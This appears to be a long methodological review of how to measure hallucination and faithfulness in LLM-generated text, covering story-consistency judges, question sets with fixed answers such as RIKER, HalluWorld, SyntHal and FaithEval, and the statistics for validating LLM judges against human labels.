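GPT-5 and GPT-4o made equally few errors per story, but GPT-4o wrote about a seventh as much, so its error density was six times as high. GPT-4o also fell far short of the requested length, which error density doesn't penalize. Li and colleagues therefore added a second score that ranks the systems' stories for each prompt by words / (1 + errors). This score rewards length too much, since a 10,000-word story with one error (5,000) beats a flawless one of 4,000 words. LongWriter-Zero ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro on this score despite having more than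 twice the error density.

Most errors concerned factual details or the timeline. On average, conflicting statements about geography or dates were about 30% of the story's length apart. Switches of narrative perspective were only 5% apart, so a checker could find most of them by reading a page at a time.

To test the checker, the researchers had a model write 200 stories with five planted errors each. The checker found 55% of the errors, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional writers found 17% according to the paper's text, or 14% according to its table. The checker is clearly better than a person reading once, but it misses so many errors that the real error densities are probably higher than the reported ones.

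### Using the method with a separate source

ConStory-Bench has no source description, so a story that says Harrowmere was founded in 821 would pass as long as the date never changed, even if the world's record says 812. To test faithfulness, a tester can give the judge the source followed by the story and require it to quote one passage from each when it reports an error. To report the wrong date, the judge would have to quote "founded, 812" from the record and the sentence with 821 from the story. A program can then confirm that both quotations exist.

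This method finds only contradictions. If a text calls Ysolt Venn a widow and the record never mentions a marriage, the record contains nothing to quote against the claim. Finding unsupported additions like this still requires splitting the text into claims, and finding omissions requires looking for each source fact in the text. The original check is also still useful, because a story can contradict itself about something the record never mentions, for example by calling Venn a widow in one chapter and bringing her husband home in the next.

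A tester also has to decide which facts the story may change. If the task is to describe Harrowmere as it is in the record, any mention of its having walls contradicts "town walls, none", but a story that continues the town's history may have the town build walls and mention them later without contradicting the record.

### When the story is too long for the judge

Li and colleagues found that the number of reported errors grew roughly in line with length, which is why dividing by length seemed fair. But their stories were mostly under 10,000 words. Wan and Chen had DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge much longer ones, written from 20 prompts by an early version of their own system:

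| Target length in words | Contradictions reported per story | Expected at the 20,000-word rate | Reported per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 1.78 |
| 50,000 | 6.8 | 9.3 | 1.32 |
| 100,000 | 9.3 | 18.5 | 0.91 |

The longest stories were five times as long as the shortest, but the judge reported only two and a half times as many contradictions. Wan and Chen think the judge can't list every error in a text that long, so the lower density of reported contradictions may not mean that the system becomes more consistent as it writes more. The original counting method would make this problem worse. Its released code counts how many of the 19 types occur at least once, so a story with six conflicting ages scores the same as a story with one.

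Their remedy is to have the judge read the whole story but look for errors only at the end. They place a marker before the last 10,000 words or so. The judge may report a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker, while the earlier one can be anywhere. The density is the number of errors per 10,000 words of this window. Seven contradictions in a 10,000-word window give a density of 7, whether the story has 20,000 words or 100,000.

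The windows have to be about equal in length, because the judge tends to report more errors per word in a smaller window. In one set of stories with short chapters, the last seven chapters came to 9,300 words, compared with 10,500 for the rival system, so Wan and Chen used eight chapters.

With windows, the density no longer halves as stories get longer. The table compares two ways of giving a model information about what it has already written. One rewrites a running summary after each chapter, and the other keeps a structured record of characters, past events and unresolved plot points.

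| Writer and memory | 10,000 words | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.17 | 10.92 | 11.46 | 11.82 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | 6.39 | 8.35 | 8.91 | 7.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.65 | 8.97 | 9.10 | 9.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, record | 6.83 | 7.70 | 7.69 | 7.22 |

With a summary, errors became more frequent as the stories grew. In one 100,000-word story, a doctor was born in 1961 in an early chapter, "approximately 1963" in the summary and on 6 February 1963 near the end. The record prevented many such errors, but it could also preserve one. When Luna renamed a Bishop Armitage "Haldane" in a later chapter, the new name went into the record and stayed. A tester who compared chapters with the record alone would have missed the change, so the judge needs the full text.

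These densities can't be compared with Li and colleagues'. When Luna wrote 10,000-word stories in one go, its density was 5.43 even by the stricter count of error types. GPT-5, an older model from the same company, scored 0.113 in the original study. Luna is very unlikely to be nearly 50 times worse. Most of the gap probably comes from the judges and their instructions, so an error density is hard to interpret without knowing which judge produced it.

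A judge that checks only the last 10,000 words for errors must still compare them with the first 90,000. To test whether judges can do this, Wan and Chen planted 120 pairs of contradictory statements, with the later statement always in the last 10,000 words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported every pair, including some about 101,000 words apart, and put all but one in the right category. This suggests that its low error counts for whole stories came from listing too few errors, not from losing track of early facts. A weaker judge found 93% of the pairs in the shorter stories and 53% in the longer ones, so a tester should run this check on any new judge.

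The planted statements were explicit and easy to notice, unlike many of the clues in NoCha. Of the 24 planted pairs that did not conflict, the judge wrongly reported 25% as the type of contradiction under test. It assigned each real contradiction to about four types on average, so the densities in the table above count some errors several times.

The windows have two other weaknesses. Wan and Chen count abandoned plot threads over the whole story but divide them by the length of the window, which inflates the density of these errors in long stories. In the 100,000-word stories written with the record, abandoned threads made up 12% of reported errors for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 26% for Luna. Leaving them out did not change which memory method did better at 20,000 words and above. The windows also cover only the ending, where a writer has the most earlier material to contradict, so the error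 density there may not represent the story as a whole.

A tester with a separate source description can avoid the second weakness by dividing the whole text into windows of equal length. In each round, the judge gets the source and all the earlier text but reports errors in only one window. A 100,000-word text takes about ten rounds of judging instead of one.

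## Asking questions whose answers are fixed in advance

A tester can avoid much of the difficulty of scoring free text by not asking for any. Instead of requesting a description of Harrowmere, the tester asks short questions and works out the answers from the reference world beforehand:

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| In what year was Harrowmere founded? | 812 |
| How many years after that did Ysolt Venn's reign begin? | 229 |
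| Who was Ysolt Venn's husband? | unknown |
| Who rules the town of Eddlemoor? | unknown |

A program compares each reply with the correct answer, as in PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds. Nobody has to split a text into claims or trust an LLM judge, and the same reply always gets the same mark. The matching rules still need some care, because the program should accept "in the year 812" but not "812 or 821".

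Short answers don't show what a model would write unprompted. A model that correctly answers "unknown" to the question about a husband may still call Ysolt Venn a widow when it describes the town. The question also implies that she had a husband, and a model that wrongly accepts this might never have mentioned her marriage unprompted. Questions also can't measure omissions, because the tester has already chosen which facts matter.

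### RIKER: leases, sales reports and staff reviews

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) applies this method to invented business documents. In its RIKER test, a program fills a database with facts, uses templates to turn them into documents, and computes the answers from the database, much as PhantomWiki does. The program draws names from shared pools, so the agent who closes a lease can also appear in a sales report and a staff review. It also varies the documents' tone, section order and standard wording.

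The questions have twelve levels of difficulty, in three groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| One document | What is the monthly rent? How long does the lease last? |
| Several documents | How many leases does this landlord have? What is their total monthly rent? |
| Nothing to find | Questions about a person who appears nowhere, or about the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause |

For people who appear nowhere, the program uses leftover names from the same pools, so the names look like all the others. The correct reply to a question about them is "unknown", and any specific answer is made up. Roig calls the share of wrong answers in this group the *fabrication rate*.

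Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses, and so has a commercial interest in this kind of evaluation. Another company, Signal65, donated computing time. Fixed rules leave less room for bias than a judge's opinion would, but Roig still chose the documents, questions and models.

The first study tested 33 open-weight models with all the documents in the prompt. The shortest collection had about 32,000 tokens, and 24 models also received one of 128,000 tokens. Only 11 could take the longest, which had 200,000.

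As the collections grew, scores fell most on questions that required several documents. On these, Qwen3-Next-80B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell from 92.6% with the shortest collection to 59.6% with the longest, but on questions about one document it fell only from 91.4% to 88.8%. Length is only part of the reason, because the number of leases also rises from 10 to 60, so a question about a landlord's total rent can involve many more figures.

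Roig also generated three more collections of 128,000 tokens with new names and facts, and tested four models on them. Across all four collections, the two best models' scores varied by only 1.5 percentage points, and the weakest model's by 6.1. A tester can therefore replace a leaked collection with a new one and expect similar results, at least for strong models.

The fabrication rates in the main experiment are less reliable. At the shortest length, only about 11 of the 110 questions had no answer in the collection. Qwen3-Next-80B's fabrication rate was 40.9% at that length and 9.6% on the next longest collection, a difference Roig attributes to the small number of questions. In a later study with many more questions, the model's rate at the shortest length was 7.0%.

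### How often 35 models invented an answer

The later study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), tested 35 open-weight models, again with fewer at the longer lengths. It used 172 billion tokens and four settings of *temperature*, which controls how random a model's word choices are. The table shows percentages for six of the models. "Correct" covers all three groups of questions, and "invented" is the fabrication rate.

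| Model | Correct, 32K | Correct, 128K | Correct, 200K | Invented, 32K | Invented, 128K | Invented, 200K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.4 | 87.4 | not tested | 1.2 | 3.2 | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.5 | 90.5 | not tested | 6.4 | 7.4 | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.9 | 87.9 | 82.7 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3 | 85.8 | 37.7 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 69.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.5 | 63.9 | 61.6 | 28.1 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
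| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.8 | 42.1 | not tested | 49.5 | 56.7 | not tested |

GLM 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate at the two shorter lengths. At 32K, the median model invented an answer to about one in four questions that had none, and only seven of the 35 models stayed below 10%. At 128K, only five of 26 did.

These figures are best cases, because each uses the temperature and hardware that gave the best result on that measure. A user who picked one setting in advance would probably see somewhat worse results. But the rates apply only to questions whose answers aren't in the documents. GLM 4.5's 1.2% does not mean that it invents 1.2% of all its answers, and the rate in ordinary use depends on how often people ask such questions.

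Roig stresses that none of the 11 models tested at 200K stayed below 10%. But GLM 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and several others with low rates at 128K were not tested at 200K because they did not support such long inputs. The collapse of GLM 4.6 is better evidence that length matters, since it compares the same model at different lengths. Testing that model only at 32K would not have revealed the problem.

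Temperature mattered much less than the choice of model. Many developers set it to zero, hoping for more accurate answers. Zero gave the highest overall accuracy in 60% of the combinations of model, length and hardware, but a higher temperature gave a lower fabrication rate in 53% of them. Models were also more likely to get stuck repeating themselves on long inputs at temperature zero. At 200K, GLM 4.7 did so on 2.6% of questions at zero and 0.05% at the highest temperature.

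The study is limited to English and to models from 2025 or earlier, and it includes no closed models such as GPT or Claude. Roig says nobody has replicated the findings with another method. The documents are also tidier than most real ones, which may contradict one another or contain scanning errors.

### Finding facts and declining to invent them

Both studies found that a model that is good at locating facts can still invent answers when the fact is missing. At 32K, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B each answered about nine in ten single-document questions correctly. But GLM 4.5 Air invented answers to 3.4% of the unanswerable questions, while Llama 3.1 70B did so for 49.5%.

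A model that always gives the closest match it can find does well when the answer exists but fails when it doesn't. A test with only answerable questions would not reveal this weakness.

Finding facts and avoiding fabrication are more closely related than Roig suggests in calling them weakly correlated. Across the 35 models' published scores at 32K, the correlation between single-document accuracy and fabrication is about −0.7. Models that find facts well usually invent fewer, although the Llama models are notable exceptions. The abilities are still separate enough that a tester has to measure both.

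One of the first study's main examples also looks less convincing now, because some of DeepSeek V3.1's apparent weakness may have come from how Roig ran the model. In a larger test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, DeepSeek V3.1 found 95.1% of the facts but had a fabrication rate of 17.3%, compared with 2.1% for GLM 4.5. (The paper gives this test's length as both 32K and 128K, but the token count fits 32K.) In the later study, DeepSeek V3.1's fabrication rate at 32K was 6% to 8% on Nvidia chips and about 14% on the AMD chips that Roig had also used for the first study. Roig suspects that different versions of the software running the model caused the difference.

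### HalluWorld: grids, chess and computer terminals

Liu and colleagues built HalluWorld, published in May 2026, on their definition of hallucination as a conflict with a reference world. It has three settings:

- **Grid worlds** are rooms on a squared map, with keys, doors, coloured balls, fire and flooding. There are 839 questions about them.
- **Chess** has 350 questions. A program takes a position from a real puzzle and plays random legal moves, 14 by default, so that the model can't rely on a familiar game.
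- **Terminals** are records of an AI agent typing commands into a Linux computer. There are 529 questions, and each record has up to about 60,000 characters.

The questions come in five kinds:

| Kind | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | read something in view | How many blue balls do you see? |
| Memory | recall something seen earlier | What was under the boulder at the start? |
| Causal | explain or predict an effect | If White makes this move, will the other side be in check? |
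| Uncertainty | recognize that the evidence is insufficient | What is in the room you have not entered? |
| Compound | combine evidence from several places | Which kind of edit accompanied every change to this folder? |

Chess has no uncertainty questions, because the board shows the whole position.

The grid worlds gave these error rates, in percent:

| Model | Perceptual | Memory | Causal | Uncertainty | Compound |
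|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 5.9 | 25.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 20.1 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended reasoning | 1.7 | 3.8 | 25.2 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5.4 | 6.2 | 47.4 | 1.9 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.9 | 39.0 | 30.9 | 5.1 | 28.7 |

GPT-5.5 almost never misread what it was shown but got a quarter of the causal questions wrong. GPT-4o-mini, a much older and smaller model, made nearly 90 times as many perceptual errors but only slightly more causal ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so these rates are no longer the best available, and the gap between reading and predicting is the more useful result.

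Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers, reduced perceptual errors but increased causal ones in both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to make up intermediate steps. Written notices inside the grid worlds also led to more errors. In one level, Claude Opus 4.6 made errors on 28.4% of questions without a notice board and 42.0% with one, even though the notice was accurate.

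A model that wrongly predicts which squares will flood may have read the map perfectly and made a mistake in its reasoning, so a wrong prediction is not quite the same as an unfaithful statement. The perceptual, memory and uncertainty scores are the most relevant to whether a model will report a source accurately.

In the chess test, the researchers also gave the models a second description of the board, written in standard notation with two pieces swapped. GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0%, although it still had the correct board in its input. Without reasoning, its error rate on the unaltered boards was 48.3%, which is not far from guessing, since many of the questions have yes-or-no answers.

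The terminal and grid-world results differ most on uncertainty. When the right answer was that the record didn't settle the question, GPT-5.5 was wrong 23.1% of the time in the terminal, compared with 0.1% in the grid worlds. On the other four kinds of terminal question, its error rate was below 3%. Noticing that a room is out of sight seems to be much easier than noticing that thousands of lines of output never mention a particular fact.

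However, a language model wrote the terminal questions and their answers from records of the files, and also rated whether each question had a clear answer. The researchers kept only questions with the top rating, but some answers may still be wrong. Marking by fixed rules is repeatable, but it doesn't correct those errors. The comparison between models is also uneven, because reasoning models could use over 16,000 tokens and the others only 256. The researchers acknowledge that this probably exaggerates the difference in ability.

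### Asking about things that don't exist

*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea of unanswerable questions further with SyntHal, a test of 3,000 questions about invented subjects, such as "Who is the CEO of Dalete Systems?" The model gets no source. Because the subjects are invented, any specific answer counts as an error, and the right response is to decline.

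The tester must make sure the invented names don't belong to anything real. The researchers searched Wikipedia and Wikidata and found possible matches for only five questions, all about superheroes with names like "Captain Lara". The search can't rule out matches with private individuals. One of their published examples asks who Emily Brown's father is, and there must be many Emily Browns. A specific answer would still be unjustified, because the question doesn't specify which one.

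An LLM judge classified each reply by whether it gave a specific answer, which is much easier than judging whether a long text is faithful. Its labels matched a human check on all 200 replies sampled. A simple program that looked for phrases such as "I do not have information" matched the judge's labels 96.4% of the time, so a tester could use the program instead and get nearly the same results.

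Small changes to the instructions had a huge effect. The table shows the percentage of questions to which each model gave a specific answer:

| Model | Told to answer in a short phrase | No instruction | Told to say "I don't know" if unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1 | 27.2 | 0 |
| Gemma-7B | 63.5 | 37.8 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.0 | 26.7 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5 | 0.1 | below 0.1 |

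With the first instruction, Qwen looks far more likely to invent answers than Gemma. With no instruction, it does better than Gemma, and with the last instruction, both are perfect. A fabrication rate therefore means little unless the tester also publishes the exact instructions. These results are also a reason to be cautious about short answers in general, since asking for a brief reply can discourage a model from explaining that it doesn't know.

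The kind of fact mattered too. Models invented more answers about relations such as a star's constellation or a landmark's country than about others. To explain this, Lu and colleagues tested how well a single linear formula could predict a model's internal representation of an answer from that of the subject:

*ô* = *W* *s* + *b*

Here *s* is a list of numbers that represents the subject inside the model, and *ô* is the predicted list for the answer. *W* and *b* are the same for every subject of a given relation. The better this formula worked for a relation, the more often models invented answers to questions about it, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84 for the four models.

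The researchers think such relations make it easy for a model to produce a plausible answer without knowing the subject, but they acknowledge that a correlation doesn't prove this. A simpler explanation is that some relations are easy to guess because they have few possible answers. When the researchers adjusted for the effective number of answers, the link with the formula was no longer statistically significant, though it held under most of their other adjustments. Whatever the cause, a test with many questions about countries will probably produce a higher fabrication rate than one about company bosses, so two tests are comparable only if they have a similar mix of questions.

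### Passages that are incomplete, inconsistent or false

*FaithEval*, by contrast, always gives the model a source. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, wrote about 4,900 problems in which something is wrong with the passage:

| Passage | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable (2,400) | The question is about how people in Dallas commuted in 2009, but the passage compares the options only for 2015. | unknown |
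| Inconsistent (1,500) | Two documents give different names for the tiger in *Life of Pi*. | conflict |
| Counterfactual (1,000) | A passage presents wood as magnetic, and the question is why a branch floats. | wood is magnetic |

A language model wrote or altered the passages, and another checked that each one supported the intended answer and no other. Three crowdworkers also judged every example with inconsistent passages, which were the hardest to check. For the counterfactual passages, the researchers relied on a program that checked whether the words of the answer appeared in the passage, after a small study found that people almost always agreed with the program.

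The researchers told the models to use only the passage and counted a reply as correct if it mentioned the expected answer. This check is easy to automate, but it could pass a reply that mentions the answer only to reject it. The researchers also tried accepting other ways of saying "unknown", which changed the strongest models' scores by less than one percentage point.

The models date from September 2024 or earlier, so the results are out of date. On the science questions, GPT-4o gave the true answer 96.3% of the time with no passage. With a counterfactual passage, it gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time, although people could find that answer in 95% of sampled cases. The effect is far larger than the one Kochelka and colleagues found with altered facts about Czech and Slovak subjects. One likely reason is that GPT-4o had already learned the true answers.

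Unanswerable passages lowered every model's score by 13.6 to 68.4 points compared with the original passages. The score of Phi-3-medium, a small model from Microsoft, fell from 75.8% to 7.4%, even though it was instructed to answer "unknown" when the information was missing. On inconsistent passages, OpenAI's GPT-4 models averaged about 89% and the Phi-3 models about 6%.

Telling a model to watch for problems can make it less accurate when there are none. When Ming and colleagues added the instruction about conflicts to questions with ordinary, consistent passages, accuracy fell from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o. Models with perfect scores on SyntHal may have a similar weakness, which SyntHal can't reveal because the correct response to every question in it is a refusal. A tester should therefore mix answerable and unanswerable questions under the same instructions.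 If a model replies "unknown" when asked about Ysolt Venn's husband, the tester should check whether it gives the same reply when asked what year Harrowmere was founded.

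## Measuring the errors of the automatic scorer

Unless the answers are fixed in advance, testers usually use an entailment model or an LLM judge to find errors in generated text. These scorers can pass a wrong claim, such as that Harrowmere was founded in 821, or flag a correct one. *Sensitivity* is the share of wrong claims that the scorer flags, and *specificity* is the share of correct claims that it passes.

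Suppose a model writes 10,000 claims, 2% of which are wrong, and the scorer flags 80% of the wrong claims and 5% of the correct ones. Its specificity is then 95%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Good claims | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All claims | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The scorer flags 6.5% of the claims, more than three times the true error rate, and only a quarter of the flagged claims are real errors. Good claims are so common that even a small false-alarm rate produces more false flags than there are real errors. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about rare violations of content rules. In this example, halving the false-alarm rate would lower the flagged rate to about 4.1%, while halving the sensitivity would lower it to 5.7%.

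### Labelling a sample by hand

To measure both kinds of mistake, a tester needs texts that people have checked:

1. Draw a sample with equal numbers of texts from each model and each type of source.
2. Have at least two people label it without knowing which model wrote a text or what the scorer decided.
3. Set part of the sample aside before adjusting the judge's instructions.
4. Run the finished scorer on that part, and report agreement, misses and false alarms for each model and source type.

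The third step matters because a judge can look much better on the texts used to tune it than on new ones, as DeepSeek did in the Czech and Slovak study. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) used separate texts for each task, with 84 to choose the judges' instructions, 12 to check the crowdworkers and 1,200 to compare the judges with people.

Sensitivity is hard to measure when errors are rare. A random sample of 500 claims from the example above would contain only about ten wrong ones. Choosing texts that the judge has flagged gives people more errors to check. Song and colleagues picked their 60 inputs to cover the kinds of error that GPT-5.1, their main judge, had reported. But such a sample is poor at revealing errors the judge misses. A tester can instead plant known errors in good texts, although planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

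People miss errors too. In *JuICE* (2026), a test of how well judges find cultural errors, two native speakers and two LLM judges first marked each text separately. The native speakers then checked the marks, including marks made only by LLM judges, which can recover errors that both people overlooked. But the final data include only errors that every human checker accepted, so a judge gets no credit for finding a disputed one.

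### Agreement beyond chance

The scorer in the example agrees with correct labels on 94.7% of claims. A useless scorer that never flags anything would agree on 98%. *Kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the scorer flagged the same number of claims at random. Here it is 0.065 × 0.02 + 0.935 × 0.98 = 0.9176, so kappa is about 0.36. The scorer that flags nothing has a kappa of 0.

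*Weighted kappa*, which the Czech and Slovak study used for its scores from 1 to 5, assigns each disagreement a penalty, often the square of the difference. With squared penalties, a 4 in place of a 5 adds 1, and a 1 in place of a 5 adds 16. The tester averages the penalty over all texts, then shuffles the judge's scores among the texts and averages again. If the real average is 0.5 and the shuffled average is 2, weighted kappa is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

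Kappa depends on how common errors are as well as on the scorer. If 40% of the claims were wrong, the same scorer would have a kappa of 0.77. A kappa from a sample with many errors is therefore weak evidence of how well the scorer will do on texts with few errors, so the tester should also report sensitivity and specificity.

### The GEM 2024 shared task

The GEM competition gives a detailed comparison of human and LLM scores. Mille and colleagues built six test sets by making factual, counterfactual and fictional versions of two collections of facts. One collection was the 2020 WebNLG test set, which had been public for more than three years. The other was a new set of Wikidata facts about people, with 74 properties that WebNLG doesn't use. The evaluation used 180 records from each test set.

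Sedoc and colleagues published the results in October 2025. Crowdworkers and four LLMs rated 8,280 English and 3,240 Spanish texts for omissions, additions, grammar and fluency on a scale of 1 to 7, where 7 is best. The crowdworkers gave 62,756 ratings in English and 27,936 in Spanish. The LLMs, which are all now old, gave 184,308. The researchers paid to use three of the LLMs, which cost less than $60 in total.

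The table shows average English scores for the six systems that took part in all six test sets:

| System | Omissions, people | Omissions, LLMs | Additions, people | Additions, LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | 5.89 | 6.85 | 5.66 | 6.80 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | 5.58 | 6.57 | 5.60 | 6.83 |
| RDFpyrealb | 5.57 | 6.78 | 5.24 | 6.73 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | 5.43 | 6.56 | 5.31 | 6.74 |
| OSU-CompLing | 4.73 | 6.19 | 4.56 | 6.60 |
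| DCU-NLG-Small | 4.47 | 5.46 | 4.31 | 5.92 |

The LLMs ranked the systems almost as people did. Among the six systems, the rank correlation was 0.94 for both omissions and additions, which means that one pair of adjacent systems swapped places in each ranking. The rankings were also similar in Spanish, where only three systems competed.

The LLMs scored every system higher than people did. On the English WebNLG sets, they gave SaarLST 6.78 for omissions and people gave it 5.75. The gap varies, so subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct it. For additions, it is 1.1 points for SaarLST and 2.0 for OSU-CompLing. The LLMs also gave so many perfect scores that they could hardly separate the better systems. On additions, the top four are within 0.10 points by the LLMs' scores and within 0.42 by people's.

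Agreement on single texts was much weaker. Most correlations between LLM and human scores for omissions and additions were between 0.4 and 0.5 in English, and between 0.5 and 0.7 in Spanish. Each system's average covers 1,080 texts, so many individual mistakes cancel out. A judge can therefore rank systems well even when its scores are a poor guide to whether a particular text contains an error.

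The human scores are an imperfect standard. Agreement (alpha) among the English raters was 0.64 for omissions and 0.67 for additions, after the organizers had removed workers who agreed poorly with the rest. Removing those workers raises agreement but doesn't show that the others were right. RDFpyrealb, which uses handwritten rules and no language model, got the lowest grammar scores from both people and LLMs, but the LLMs ranked it higher for accuracy than people did. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that clumsy sentences lowered people's accuracy scores. If so, the LLMs may have judged this system's accuracy better than people did.

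The scores for the three versions also differ between people and LLMs. These are averages over the same six systems:

| Version | Omissions, people | Omissions, LLMs | Additions, people | Additions, LLMs | Grammar, people | Grammar, LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 5.39 | 6.46 | 5.34 | 6.65 | 5.57 | 6.69 |
| Counterfactual | 5.22 | 6.30 | 4.95 | 6.52 | 5.28 | 6.65 |
| Fictional | 5.23 | 6.44 | 5.05 | 6.64 | 5.33 | 6.77 |

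When the facts were invented, the systems' scores on additions were 0.29 points lower according to human raters but only 0.01 lower according to the LLMs. A researcher with only one set of scores could therefore conclude either that invented facts made a difference or that they made almost none, depending on the set. People also gave the fictional texts lower marks for grammar, which suggests that strange names may have made them rate these texts lower in general. The systems may also have added more to the fictional texts without the LLMs detecting it.

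### Judges that mark the error

Some judges mark the words that are wrong, which is more useful to someone checking or correcting a text. Ordinary kappa doesn't work for these marks because, as Kasner and colleagues point out, there is no fixed list of items to agree about. They measured how much the marked passages overlapped, in characters.

If a person marks "the widow" in the Harrowmere sentence and the judge marks "widow", the judge covers five of the person's nine characters. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.56 and its F1 is 0.71, even though both found the same error. *Enoki* (2026) gives real examples of this. Annotators often mark a whole phrase around a mistake, so a more exact judge scores lower.

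Kasner and colleagues found only moderate agreement between LLMs and people, though it could match the agreement among qualified crowdworkers. Agreement depended heavily on the instructions. On the texts used to choose them, removing the detailed guidelines lowered the overlap between Llama 3.3's marks and the researchers' own from 0.20 to 0.11. Asking the model to reason first lowered it to 0.09, because the model tended to produce arguments for leaving errors unmarked.

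Human annotators also disagree about translation errors. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), two rounds of human marking had an overlap of at most 0.51. LLMs usually agreed with people less than that, especially on rare kinds of error. The LLMs also varied widely in how well they agreed with people about which passages had no errors. Qwen3.5-397B agreed with people more than the two human rounds agreed with each other, while DeepSeek-V3.1 agreed very little. A validation sample therefore needs some texts without errors to expose a judge that marks too many.

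Agreement improves as the marks are added up. Among Song and colleagues' three annotators, alpha was 0.37 for individual words, 0.58 for the number of errors in a text and 0.90 for a system's average. (The high figures for "incorrect fact" and "other" given earlier were also for whole systems. On single texts, agreement about incorrect facts was 0.55.)

GPT-5.1's error counts correlated with the human counts at 0.73 to 0.94 across the five kinds of data. Song and colleagues take this as strong support for the judge, but each correlation was calculated from only four systems. With four points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant, and none of these did.

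The category assigned to an error can depend heavily on which model is the judge. On the same 240 texts, GPT-5.1 marked 80 passages as uncheckable and 35 as misleading, while Gemini 2.5 Pro marked 25 as uncheckable and 95 as misleading. A tester who reports unsupported additions separately should check that the judge follows the chosen rule for classifying them.

Replacing the judge may affect comparisons between models less than it affects absolute scores. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) scored marked passages with two judges, Qwen3.5 and GLM 4.7. The absolute scores changed slightly, but the models' results were highly correlated between the two judges.

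### Hard cases and known errors

Judges can score low on a test because of how the researchers chose the cases. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected summaries by ten models and selected passages for which five automatic detectors disagreed about most of the summaries. Human annotators then labelled 660 of these summaries. Their agreement was sometimes as low as 0 when they worked alone, and it rose considerably after they discussed their differences.

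The best detector, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 58%, while guessing would give 50%. The poor result is partly due to the selection of mostly cases on which the detectors disagreed. When five detectors split three to two, at most three can be right, so their average accuracy on such cases can't exceed 60%. The result doesn't show that detectors were nearly useless on ordinary summaries, or that they were right whenever they agreed, because the selection mostly left out cases on which all five made the same mistake.

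FaithBench also had a label for "benign" additions, which the source doesn't support but a reader would accept. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had clearly unwanted errors in 49% of its summaries, which ranked it fourth of ten models. When benign and questionable cases also counted, it had errors in 84% and tied for seventh.

Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, avoided disputes about the truth by using his own life. He asked models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked the false statements himself. The models had no source to follow, so this was a test of factuality. He then gave five LLM judges a list of the false statements he had found across all the biographies, and asked which ones appeared in each text:

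| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Recall here is the same as sensitivity. The wide range is a good reason to validate each judge, but even 0.93 applies only to an easy version of the task. The judges had to match a text against known errors and, as Monperrus acknowledges, couldn't find new ones. If a new model invented a different birthplace, the judges would miss the error. For an invented world, the tester can give the judge the full record instead of a list of errors, but would then need to measure the judge's accuracy again.

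### Correcting the flagged rate

If the tester knows how often the scorer is wrong, a formula from 1978 by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen can recover the true error rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a short derivation. The flagged claims are the wrong ones that the scorer catches plus the good ones that it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

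Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the example, this gives the correct value: (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75 = 0.02. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for accuracy. In that paper, a "positive" is a correct answer, so its sensitivity is the specificity here, and vice versa.

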